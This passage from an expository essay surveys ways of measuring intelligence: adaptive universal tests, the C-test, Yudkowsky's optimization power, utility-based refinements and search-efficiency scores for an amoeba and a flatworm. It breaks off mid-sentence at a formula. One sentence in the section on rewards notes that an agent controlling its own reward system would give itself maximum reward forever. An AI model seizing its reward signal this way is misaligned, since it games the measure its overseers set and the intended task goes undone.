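They first replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that includes time. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the largest number of computing steps it takes to respond. A 20-bit program that never needs more than 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30, while an 18-bit program that sometimes needs a million steps has a complexity of about 38. The examiner limits the number of turns, which makes the calculation finite. The measure also keeps out environments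 that would leave the test-taker waiting for hours after each action.

Many environments are useless for testing, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that an agent can always affect its future rewards. They also let rewards run from −1 to 1 and require random behaviour to receive an average reward of 0. Otherwise, an environment that gives every agent high rewards would raise the scores of agents that had learned nothing.

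In one of their examples, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. It gains a point if the cell matching its button holds the white ball and loses a point if it holds the black one. The balls appear in one of four equally likely arrangements. Always pressing the first button earns an average of 1/2, always pressing the second or third earns −1/4, and pressing at random earns 0. A robot that learned to press the button matching the white ball's cell would earn 1 every time.

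The test then adapts to whoever is taking it. It starts with the simplest environment and allows only a microsecond. After each environment, the time allowed grows by half, and the complexity level ξ changes with the average reward r:

new ξ = ξ × (1 + r/2)

From level 10, an average reward of 0.6 moves the agent up to level 13, while −0.2 moves it down to level 9. No environment appears twice, so memorising answers doesn't help. The examiner can stop the test at any time. The score is the agent's average reward over all the environments so far, and it becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

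This procedure makes speed matter a great deal in short tests. The time allowed first passes one second in the 36th environment. Suppose a person is too slow to earn anything in the first 35 environments and then averages 0.6 over the next ten, for a total test time of just under three minutes. The person's score is 10 × 0.6 / 45 = 0.13. A program that was no better at the tasks but could act within a microsecond would score 0.6. The person's disadvantage shrinks as the test goes on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a second version that counts turns instead of seconds. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions, since a low score on the first and a high score on the second would indicate that it is intelligent but slow.

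This approach still depends on several human choices, including a starting time of one microsecond, chosen to suit current technology, and the decision to increase time by half. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also need a collection of environments that meet their conditions. One of their simpler suggestions is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns, and the agent earns more by staying close to Good and away from Evil. If the agent is in the same cell as Good and Evil is 5 cells away, the reward is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. This task requires no schooling, but it might come more naturally to creatures that move through space and chase things than to a program that handles only text.

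Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the choice of reference machine matters less as the test uses more environments and more turns. More environments reduce the effect of luck and so give a better estimate of the score on the chosen machine, but a test built on another machine might still produce a different ranking.

### Trying the tests on people and programs

The C-test, an earlier and simpler test of this kind, has had some success with people. Hernández-Orallo helped develop it in the late 1990s. Test-takers give the next letter in a series, and each series is rated by Levin's Kt, as in the letter test described earlier. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two simpler series. The designers accepted a series only if its best explanation was much simpler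 than any other, which reduces both the influence of the reference machine and arguments about the right answer.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's results on the C-test correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. This is encouraging because the difficulty of the C-test's questions came from a formula, not from how many people failed them. But it is ambiguous evidence for a universal test, because if IQ tests favour human abilities, the high correlation could mean that the C-test does too.

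The C-test was also vulnerable to specialised programs. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score respectably on some typical IQ tests, although it could do almost nothing else. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that the C-test covers at most part of intelligence. Any test with a narrow format has this problem, however carefully the difficulty of each question is calculated. Legg and Hutter also objected that completing a series requires no action. In most real situations, an agent has to gather information and plan as well as spot patterns.

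The interactive tests were meant to fix this. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, tried one on a program that learns from rewards, and Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested people as well. It is hard to know what would count as success in such trials, because there is no independent universal score to compare the results with. If people did far better than a simple program, that would only confirm what everyone expected, and if the program matched them, most readers would blame the test. Either way, they would be relying on human judgment of who is intelligent to decide whether a supposedly universal test works.

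### Simple worlds and social worlds

Any measure that favours simple environments may be a poor guide to how an agent copes with the world it lives in. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a genius who was bad at very simple things would score badly under Legg and Hutter's formula. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

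Bill Hibbard proposed leaving out all environments below some level of complexity. This would also weaken the influence of the reference machine, which affects the shortest programs most. But there is no obvious place to set the level, and a test without easy environments can't measure agents of low ability.

Using more complex environments doesn't necessarily make the test harder either. A complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its difficult part may also be hard to reach. If reaching it takes ten particular left-or-right choices in a row, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting there. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use this to partly defend simple environments. Complex environments contain many simple patterns, so an agent that can exploit simple patterns can get some reward in complex environments too.

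This defence doesn't cover other agents, which account for much of the difficulty of real life. Animals evolved among competitors, predators and relatives, while a randomly generated program has almost no chance of containing anything that behaves like them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite a study in which children did about as well as chimpanzees at physical tasks but much better at social ones. A test without other agents could therefore miss much of what distinguishes humans from chimpanzees.

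As a remedy, they suggest measuring some agents alone and then putting agents of similar ability into the environments. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explored this idea in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, using several learning algorithms that had to cooperate or compete. Adding other agents makes the test more realistic but gives up one of the main attractions of universal intelligence. An agent's score now depends on which other agents are in the environment, so the measure no longer passes the population check.

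### Rewards from outside

Universal intelligence also assumes that rewards come from the environment, which isn't true in the real world. Touching a hot stove, for example, hurts because of how the nervous system works. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate model would have a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and sets the reward. They put it inside the environment for convenience. They don't want the agent to control it, because the agent's best strategy would then be to give itself the maximum reward forever.

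This works for a test in which the examiner sets the goals, but less well for a system that already has its own. A cat that ignores the reward will score badly whether it didn't understand the task or didn't want the food.

David Gamez considers the reliance on goals and rewards a serious problem for universal measures. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), he proposes measuring a system's ability to make accurate predictions instead, and describes preliminary experiments that tracked the changing intelligence of an agent in a maze. A system can predict accurately whatever its goals, so the examiner doesn't need to give it one. But the examiner has to find out what the system is predicting, which is easy for a program with a labelled output and hard for a cat. Someone also has to decide which predictions count, and how much. The measure also ignores how well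 a system acts, so a system that predicted everything correctly but always chose the worst action would get an excellent score.

Critics have also objected that no agent can be better than another across all possible problems. The no-free-lunch theorems behind this objection assume that all problems count equally, so they don't apply to a measure that gives simple environments more weight.

Legg and Hutter deliberately don't count how much computation an agent uses. An agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. They argue that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources, since a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe find it strange to rate a very slow agent as highly as a very fast one that gets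 the same results. They add that ignoring computation makes building an intelligent machine look much easier than it is, because trying every possibility becomes an acceptable method.

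## Measuring how small a target a system hits

Universal intelligence adds up a system's expected rewards over infinitely many environments. A simpler approach is to take one result a system brought about and work out how few of the possible results would have been as good or better. Nobody has to design a test, and the system can pursue its own goals, so the method can be used even on a cat that has no interest in an examiner's rewards. But someone still has to decide which results were possible and which the system prefers.

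### From selection to small targets

In 1956 the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem is essentially selection. His paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, points out that answers are easy to produce. In a suitable code, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 73 binary digits. If each left or right turn of an air molecule counts as a digit, the molecules in each cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A child doodling at random could also write it, along with any number of false equations. As the child learns mathematics, the child becomes more selective and produces less.

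Ashby measured selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, and he saw that the amount of selection depends on the number of alternatives. If he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, he makes a one-bit selection. If his secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, the secretary makes a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber.

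In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense "a priori (to observers)". The definition therefore depends partly on the observer. They accepted this, adding that a cynic could say intelligence is "in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder".

Their main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one molecule, C₂₀H₄₃N, they listed how many structures remained possible as the program used more kinds of knowledge. The last column converts each count into the bits needed to pick out a single structure:

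| Knowledge used so far | Structures left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | 25.4 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 23.8 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 20.3 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 | 20.0 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 | 0 |

An observer who knew only the geometry would credit Dendral with narrowing the search by 25 bits, while a chemist who knew all five kinds of rule would see nothing left to search.

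Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring the power of any "mind or mindlike process" by how small a target it hits. He calls this quantity optimization power. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no other arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla isn't the best possible car, but its designers still had to hit an extremely small target.

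### The calculation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the outcome space, meaning the set of results that could have occurred, with a measure saying how much each one counts.
2. Fix the preference ordering, a ranking of the outcomes from worse to better by the aims attributed to the system.
3. Find the share of the outcome space that is at least as good as the result achieved.
4. Take the negative base-two logarithm of that share.

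If M is the measure and x is the result, the optimization power in bits is

OP(x) = −log₂ [M(outcomes at least as good as x) / M(all outcomes)]

Suppose there are eight outcomes that count equally, and a system achieves the second best. The share of outcomes at least as good as that one is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

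The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up from later in 2008, notes that you would have to reorder the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let you add the scores for complete successes on unrelated tasks. Someone who gets the best of eight outcomes on each of two such tasks scores 3 bits on each and 6 bits in total.

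The bits for partial successes don't add exactly. Suppose the eight outcomes of each task are worth 0 to 7 points, and someone gets 6 points on both tasks, which scores 2 bits for each. Six of the 64 possible pairs of outcomes total at least 12 points, so the joint result scores log₂(64/6) = 3.4 bits instead of 4.

A positive score doesn't necessarily show any ability, either. A system that picks among the eight outcomes at random averages about 1.1 bits, and with very many outcomes it averages about 1.4. A lottery winner who beats odds of 14 million to one scores 23.7 bits on one ticket. Repeating the task soon reveals such luck, but many of the results people care about, such as the outcome of a war, happen only once.

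### What counts as a possible outcome

A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings, and one of them opens it. If each setting counts as an outcome, opening the lock takes 9.97 bits. If there are only two equally weighted outcomes, "open" and "closed", it takes 1 bit. The number of bits depends on how the outcomes are defined, as it did for rolling a six.

Counting "closed" 999 times as much as "open" restores the 9.97 bits, but only because it goes back to counting dial settings. Someone could defend a different count. Suppose the lock is on a box whose contents the owner can arrange in ten ways once it is open, and we count each arrangement as an outcome. There are now ten open outcomes and 999 closed ones, so an owner who only wants the box open scores log₂(1009/10) ≈ 6.7 bits.

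The score can also grow when the task gets no harder. A program that must display the smallest non-negative whole number it can will display 0. With a ten-digit display, this is one outcome in 10¹⁰, or 33 bits, and with a twenty-digit display it is 66 bits. In the comments on Yudkowsky's first post, Phil Goetz gave a similar example of a simple function whose maximum is just as easy to find however large the space becomes.

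*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests a less arbitrary way to count, which is to weight each outcome by how likely it would be if no optimization process were present. The bits then measure how surprising the result would be without optimization. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom without any help, so it should score zero. If we instead divided the bowl into a thousand equal patches and weighted them equally, the marble would score about 10 bits for reaching the right one.

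For a lock or a marble, it's easy to imagine the situation without the system. It's much harder for a city and its mayor, because without this mayor the city would have had another one, or perhaps none. These alternatives give different baselines, so the same mayor may look powerful compared with an empty office but ordinary compared with the runner-up.

Weighting the outcomes by what someone expects also brings that person's knowledge into the score. When Shane Legg criticised the measure, Yudkowsky replied that choosing anything other than equal weights means "bringing your own intelligence into the problem". That is a fair warning, but equal weights don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what to weight equally. In the lock example, that decision changed the score by almost 9 bits.

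### Working out what a system wants

A preference ordering is easy to write down for a chess program, because its developers built it to win, but an observer has to infer the aims of an animal or an unfamiliar machine from its behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that some set of preferences will fit any behaviour. If a coin is tossed 30 times, for example, an observer could suppose that a mind wanted the exact order that came up. Every sequence would then count as a perfect success and score 30 bits.

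Yudkowsky answered that attributing an aim to a system should shorten the total description of what the system does, even after counting the description of the aim and of how well the system achieves it. Otherwise the aim has no predictive value.

Suppose a mouse runs 100 times through a maze with 16 exits, and an experimenter moves the cheese to a different exit before each run. Listing the exits the mouse takes requires 4 bits per run, or 400 bits in total. Suppose it takes 50 bits to say that the mouse heads for the cheese and reaches it nine times in ten. Someone who knows where the cheese was then needs only about 0.86 bits to describe each run, so the total is 50 + 86 = 136 bits, a saving of 264. Describing the mouse's aim shortens the total only after about 16 runs. If we claimed instead that the mouse wanted to leave by whichever exit it happened to use each time, we would have to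 list all 100 choices, and the description would be no shorter than before.

The same rule deals with a problem a commenter raised on Stuart Armstrong's later post, *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). If we tried every possible goal and kept the one with the highest score, we might conclude that everyone's goal is to obey the laws of physics, and that everyone achieves it perfectly. But this goal doesn't help an ordinary observer predict which exit the mouse will choose.

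Describing a system by its aims may save bits, but that doesn't justify attributing aims to it if a description without them saves as many. We don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is just as short. Aims are most useful when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps. Anyone playing chess against Deep Blue could be fairly sure of losing, but couldn't have predicted its next ten moves.

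This is a good answer to Hanson, who had remarked that the problem seldom causes trouble in practice. But it still depends on an observer. *Measuring Optimization Power* acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as we predict a machine's moving parts, without needing to attribute aims to it. The length of a description also depends on the language, just as a program's length depends on the reference machine.

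Some systems have no consistent ranking of outcomes. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. No outcome is better or worse overall, so Yudkowsky says we can't interpret the cycle as optimization. A commenter replied that people often have circular preferences too. Several others doubted her examples, since someone who wants security when poor and adventure when rich may have different preferences in different circumstances.

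An observer can sometimes recognise optimization without knowing its final aim. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery with flexible cables that superconduct at high temperatures. We could tell that the cables carry electricity extraordinarily well even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

He also argues that a high score is strong evidence of an optimization process behind the result. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we see a result worth 10. Chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries, but such an optimizer would never do so poorly, so the 10 bits are evidence against an optimizer. Whether a score is evidence for or against an optimizer therefore depends on what the observer believes optimizers do.

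### How objective the number is

Two people who agree on the outcomes, their weights and the preference ordering must get the same number. The number doesn't depend on a judge or on how other systems perform, so the measure passes the scorer check and the population check. The lock example shows that it fails the description check, but there are limits on how badly.

If two observers weight the outcomes differently, but their shares for any one outcome differ by at most a factor of k, their scores differ by at most log₂k bits. A factor of 8 changes the score by at most 3 bits, which matters a great deal for a lock but hardly at all for a car. In the lock example, one observer gave the open state a share of 1/1,000 and the other gave it 1/2. These shares differ by a factor of 500, so the scores differ by log₂500, or about 8.97 bits.

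Some comparisons can't be reversed by changing the weights. If two navigation programs plan the same journey and shorter is better, the program with the shorter route never scores fewer bits. Every route at least as good as the shorter one is also at least as good as the longer one, so the weighted share of such routes can't be larger for the shorter one. An unusual set of weights can at most make the two scores equal.

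Comparisons between different aims depend much more on how the outcomes are defined. Naming the top card of a shuffled pack is worth 5.7 bits. Opening the lock is worth more than that if the outcomes are dial settings, but less if they are "open" and "closed".

Nobody can count the outcomes for most real tasks, and *Measuring Optimization Power* says we won't be able to calculate exact values for them. It compares the measure to perfect probabilistic reasoning, which is also impossible in practice but gives people a standard to approximate. A rough bound may be enough in some cases. If a million random samples from an agreed outcome space contain nothing as good as the system's result, the share of outcomes that good is very likely below 3 in a million, which makes the result worth at least 18 bits.

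### What the bits leave out

Legg objected that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target can be nearly impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. For example, if each dial on the lock clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone can open the lock in at most 30 trials instead of up to 1,000, but the score is 9.97 bits in both cases.

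Ashby had already worked out how large this effect can be. In a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, finding the one right combination is worth about 6,644 bits. A searcher that can settle each component separately has only 100,000 values to test, which takes a little over a day at one per second. If it can test only complete combinations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to try, more than any conceivable computer could get through.

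A comment under Armstrong's post compares two tasks that can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both. One is subtraction, treated as a search for the number that gives a required total when added to a known number. The other is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A pocket calculator would get as many bits for subtracting as a revolutionary algorithm would for solving the formula.

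Yudkowsky replied to Legg by distinguishing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. In his view, Deep Blue was a more powerful optimizer than Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat. Once its programmers had built it, they could win games by pressing a button, but the machine still had to do the optimizing in each game.

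That distinction explains why optimization power differs from impressiveness. People are not much impressed by a solution that is obvious to any human, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that this is partly why people say AI has made no progress, since they count only what goes beyond the obvious. A measure of impressiveness would be human-centred because it would require a detailed account of how humans simplify problems.

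Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get an enormous score on some problems without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. He was right about the original proposal, which claimed to measure the power of a mind. The bits make more sense as a description of a result.

Yudkowsky's later statements fit this narrower reading. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits in an arbitrary domain. Hanson asked what distinguishes that from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader noted that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, a man who lost his limbs would become less intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that the man would have less optimization power, but said that intelligence depends on how efficiently he uses the resources he has. The bits alone don't account for resources,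 so exhaustive search usually scores best, as Tim Tyler observed.

### Ranking outcomes or valuing them

Armstrong complained that nobody had defined a "random try", and that the score measures how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. For example, an AI is nothing to fear if its plan is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better.

One commenter replied that the fault in such a case lies with the problem being solved. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is correct, but it means that the number of bits doesn't measure how much a system has gained or how much damage it could do.

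Uncertain results widen the gap. Suppose there are eight equally likely prizes, from £0 to £7. One system always gets £6, which scores 2 bits. Another has an even chance of £7 (3 bits) or £4 (1 bit), so it also averages 2 bits. If the top prize rises to £1,000, the second system's average winnings increase from £5.50 to £502, but its average score is still 2 bits because the order of the prizes hasn't changed.

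*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to include the size of such differences by using utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, chosen so that the system prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a sensible measure shouldn't change when someone picks different ones.

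Let p(y) be the probability of outcome y by default, meaning without the system's action. The original score is then

−log₂ Σ p(y)

where the sum covers the outcomes at least as good as the result. The proposed alternative asks what fraction of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, comes from those same outcomes:

−log₂ [Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst) / Σ_all p(y)(u(y) − u_worst)]

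Here is how the two formulas score three outcomes that are equally likely by default:

| Utilities | Best, by ranking | Best, by utility | Second best, by ranking | Second best, by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 1.58 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0, 9, 10, with an impossible outcome at −1,000 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Utilities were meant to give second place out of three a higher score when it is nearly as good as first. But the new formula gives second place 0 bits whether it is worth 1 or 9, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. First place scores lower when it is far ahead of the alternatives, which seems backwards.

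*Towards Measures of Optimisation* rejects the formula for a different reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. That objection is sound, since adding an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score. But the post says that a sufficiently terrible impossible outcome can make the score as low as you like, whereas the scores in the last row of the table rise, and they approach the original ranking scores as the impossible outcome gets worse.

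The post also examines John Wentworth's idea of turning utilities into probabilities by making an outcome twice as likely for each extra unit of utility. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which puts the best outcome 2 bits ahead of the worst. Multiplying the utilities by ten puts it 20 bits ahead, because these bits are just units of utility, and their size is arbitrary.

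Later in 2023, the same group asked whether any formula could do better. They compared the system's action with the default and listed six conditions for a score:

- It changes smoothly when the probabilities or utilities do.
- It stays the same if someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number.
- It stays the same if someone adds a constant to all the utilities.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
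- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- Tossing a coin to choose between two actions scores the average of their scores.

They proved that any formula meeting all six conditions is the change in expected utility, measured in some chosen unit. One example is the change divided by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Such formulas exist, so this isn't strictly an impossibility result. But the group's seventh condition was that the measure should be interesting, and they doubted that a restatement of expected utility would qualify.

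The original ranking measure fails three of the six conditions. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, leaving everything to chance averages 0.72 bits, although nothing has improved. Getting the second-best outcome for certain has an expected utility of 9 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best or worst outcome has an expected utility of 5 but averages 0.79 bits, so the worse action gets the higher score. The score also jumps when two nearly equal outcomes become exactly equal, since each then counts as at least as good as the other.

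Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the coin-toss condition. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would raise expected utility by as much as the action did. Relative entropy, which compares two sets of probabilities, is a standard measure of disturbance. A system that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores 2.3. The score is zero when there is no improvement, and a worse action never ranks above a better one. But a guaranteed win scores infinitely many bits, even if the alternative was a fair coin toss.

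One could also keep the ranking and accept that it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why this is awkward for judging anything over time. Suppose a government can rank the state of the country each year but can't put numbers on the differences, so after ten years it can't calculate an average. It could replace the ranks with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the post calls this an "unjustified hack". Otherwise, someone has to choose whether to judge the decade by its worst, median or best year.

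## Comparing a system's search cost with a reference searcher

Exhaustive search achieves the highest possible optimization power on any problem it has time to finish. A program that tries every possible timetable for a school will find the best one, and a cleverer program can't find a better one. Tim Tyler therefore objected to scoring a system only by how small a target it hits. The obvious remedy is to count the resources the search uses, but then someone has to decide which resources matter and how much use would be ordinary.

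### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's first suggestion was to divide the bits by the resources used. He also wanted a system to do well across many domains, which includes finding moves that nobody planned for. A chess program can only make legal moves, but a person who badly needed to win could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand.

Robin Hanson replied that the division made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that it was "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, both get the same number of bits per operation. But results worth 80 bits are about a trillion times rarer than results worth 40, so the second mind is probably much better designed.

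The ratio can be badly misleading when it is used to compare a system with blind search, which tries candidates at random without using any knowledge of the problem. With very many outcomes, a single random guess averages about 1.4 bits, while the best of 1,000 guesses averages about 10.8 bits, or 0.011 bits per guess. A system that finds a 40-bit result in 100 tries gets 0.4 bits per try, so by this ratio the single random guess counts as the most intelligent of the three.

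Resources also come in different kinds, and the weight given to each can change which program uses less overall. Suppose one program needs 10 hours of processor time and 1 gigabyte of memory, and another needs 2 hours and 6 gigabytes. If a gigabyte counts as much as an hour, the totals are 11 and 8, so the second program uses less. If a gigabyte counts three times as much, the totals are 13 and 20, so the first uses less.

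Economists would use market prices to compare resources such as memory and processing. Yudkowsky objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", which may value things stupidly. Using market prices also makes it impossible to ask how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets the prices. The system's own trade-offs don't settle the resources' relative value either. If a mind will give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

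Some resources can hardly be valued per unit. For example, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and Yudkowsky asked how much of a resource a writer uses when drawing on a thousand memories for a single essay.

Yudkowsky still wanted to count resources somehow. Natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments, and he thought human engineers with the same allowance would make far better products than biology has. But this comparison only shows who would do better with the same resources. He accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. A third program that needs 12 hours and 7 gigabytes is worse than both of the others however hours are weighed against gigabytes, but the first two remain unranked until someone chooses a weighting.

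Hanson's alternative was a production function, which gives a system's output for each amount of its inputs. With one input, it is a curve. Here are two invented systems, with their results in bits:

| Tries allowed | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 100 | 14 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 27 |

P is better for anyone in a hurry, and Q is better for anyone who can make 1,000 tries. A single ratio would hide this, and its value would depend on when the examiner stopped the test. Yudkowsky replied that economists also divide when they calculate how much one more unit of input adds to output. That's true, but publishing the whole curve avoids having to pick one point on it. The drawback is that curves can cross, so they often won't show which system is more intelligent overall.

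### Blind search as the reference

Another way to avoid a bare ratio is to compare the system's cost with what another searcher would have spent on the same problem. The consciousness researcher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin do this in a 2025 paper about intelligence in cells and simple animals. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

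K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost for the system to reach its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk. A system no better than chance has a K of 0. Each additional point means that the search is ten times cheaper, which is equivalent to 3.32 bits.

The system and the reference searcher must face the same problem, so Chis-Ciure and Levin list what an observer must specify: the possible states, the moves between them and their costs, the moves that are physically impossible, how good each state is for the system, and how many steps ahead it can look. They chose random search as the reference because it favours no species, size or type of body.

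Suppose there is one target among 1,000 candidates and a system finds it in 10 tries on average. A blind searcher that may repeat itself needs 1,000 tries on average, so K is log₁₀(1,000/10) = 2.00. A blind searcher that never tries the same candidate twice needs 500.5, which gives a K of 1.70. Here are the scores for several ways of opening the three-dial lock:

| Method | Average tries | K, against blind search with repeats | K, against blind search without repeats |
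|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings, with repeats | 1,000 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Every setting in order | 500.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Listening for a click on each dial | 16.5 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
| Using clues that cut the search to 10 tries | 10 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| Knowing the combination | 1 | 3.00 | 2.70 |

All five methods get the same 9.97 bits of optimization power, so K answers Tyler's objection. It also answers part of Shane Legg's complaint that the bits don't account for how easy a space is to search, because the number of clicks now affects the score. But the owner gets the highest score without searching at all.

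Like the bits, K depends on the outcome space. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that K automatically allows for the difficulty of the task, because the system's cost and the reference searcher's cost both grow with the size of the space. But the system's cost doesn't have to grow. If the display grows from ten digits to twenty, the program that displays the smallest number possible still writes 0 at once, but its K doubles from 10 to 20.

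They also say that K adds up over the independent stages of a search, provided that the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. Many ordinary tasks don't meet this condition. Suppose a system opens two such locks one after the other, in 10 tries each. The blind searcher needs 1,000 tries for each lock, so K for the whole job is log₁₀(2,000/20) = 2, the same as for one lock. The two scores of 2 add up to 4 only if the costs multiply. This would happen if, for example, both combinations had to be right at once, and the blind searcher needed a million tries while the system needed 100.

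### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate K for two organisms with very simple brains or none. The first is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical trail towards food. They assume the food is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. From measurements of how randomly moving cells spread out, they calculate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real cell's time at about 100 seconds, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for the random walk gives half the time, which lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

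The 100 seconds looks too short. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but according to the same paper, the cell pushes out a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. Even if the cell advanced by the full length each time, the journey would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5 to 1.6. The random walk's time is probably too short as well, because the formula covers only getting 100 micrometres away in any direction, and a cell that went the wrong way would still have to find the food. These two errors push K in opposite directions, so "roughly 2" may be about right, but the decimals aren't reliable.

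The second organism is *Dugesia japonica*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In an earlier experiment, Levin and other researchers kept worms in barium chloride, a poison their ancestors probably never encountered. Most of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. By day 37 they had grown new heads that could tolerate the barium, and the activity of about 2,700 of their 138,026 known gene transcripts had changed.

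Chis-Ciure and Levin treat this as a search for the right genes to adjust. They suppose that ten of the 2,700 genes had to change together, which allows about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tested one combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

They call this a minimum, but it depends heavily on the count of ten genes. With the same method, five genes would give a K of 8.6 and twenty would give 43.7, even though the worms would have done the same thing. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a billion would work, K would be about 9 lower. The gene measurements came from finished heads, so they show which genes changed but not what the worms tried along the way. Part of the response may be an old defence against other kinds of stress, in which case evolution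 did much of the searching long before the experiment.

Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the blind searcher used for comparison, and they count it as an advantage that researchers must state such assumptions to calculate K. This is a good argument for publishing the assumptions but a weaker one for ranking a worm's 21 above an amoeba's 2, since the choice of ten genes contributed more to the gap than anything the worm did. Their formula can also include energy, but both examples count only time, so they don't resolve how to weigh different resources against each other, a problem Yudkowsky also left open.

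### Comparing methods on one puzzle

Comparisons are more reliable when every searcher works on the same problem in the same form. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) compares several search algorithms on the Soma Cube, a puzzle in which seven pieces must fill a 3×3×3 cube. The puzzle has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections.

They measured each algorithm by its effective branching factor, b*. If N is the number of positions that the algorithm generates, b* is the number that satisfies

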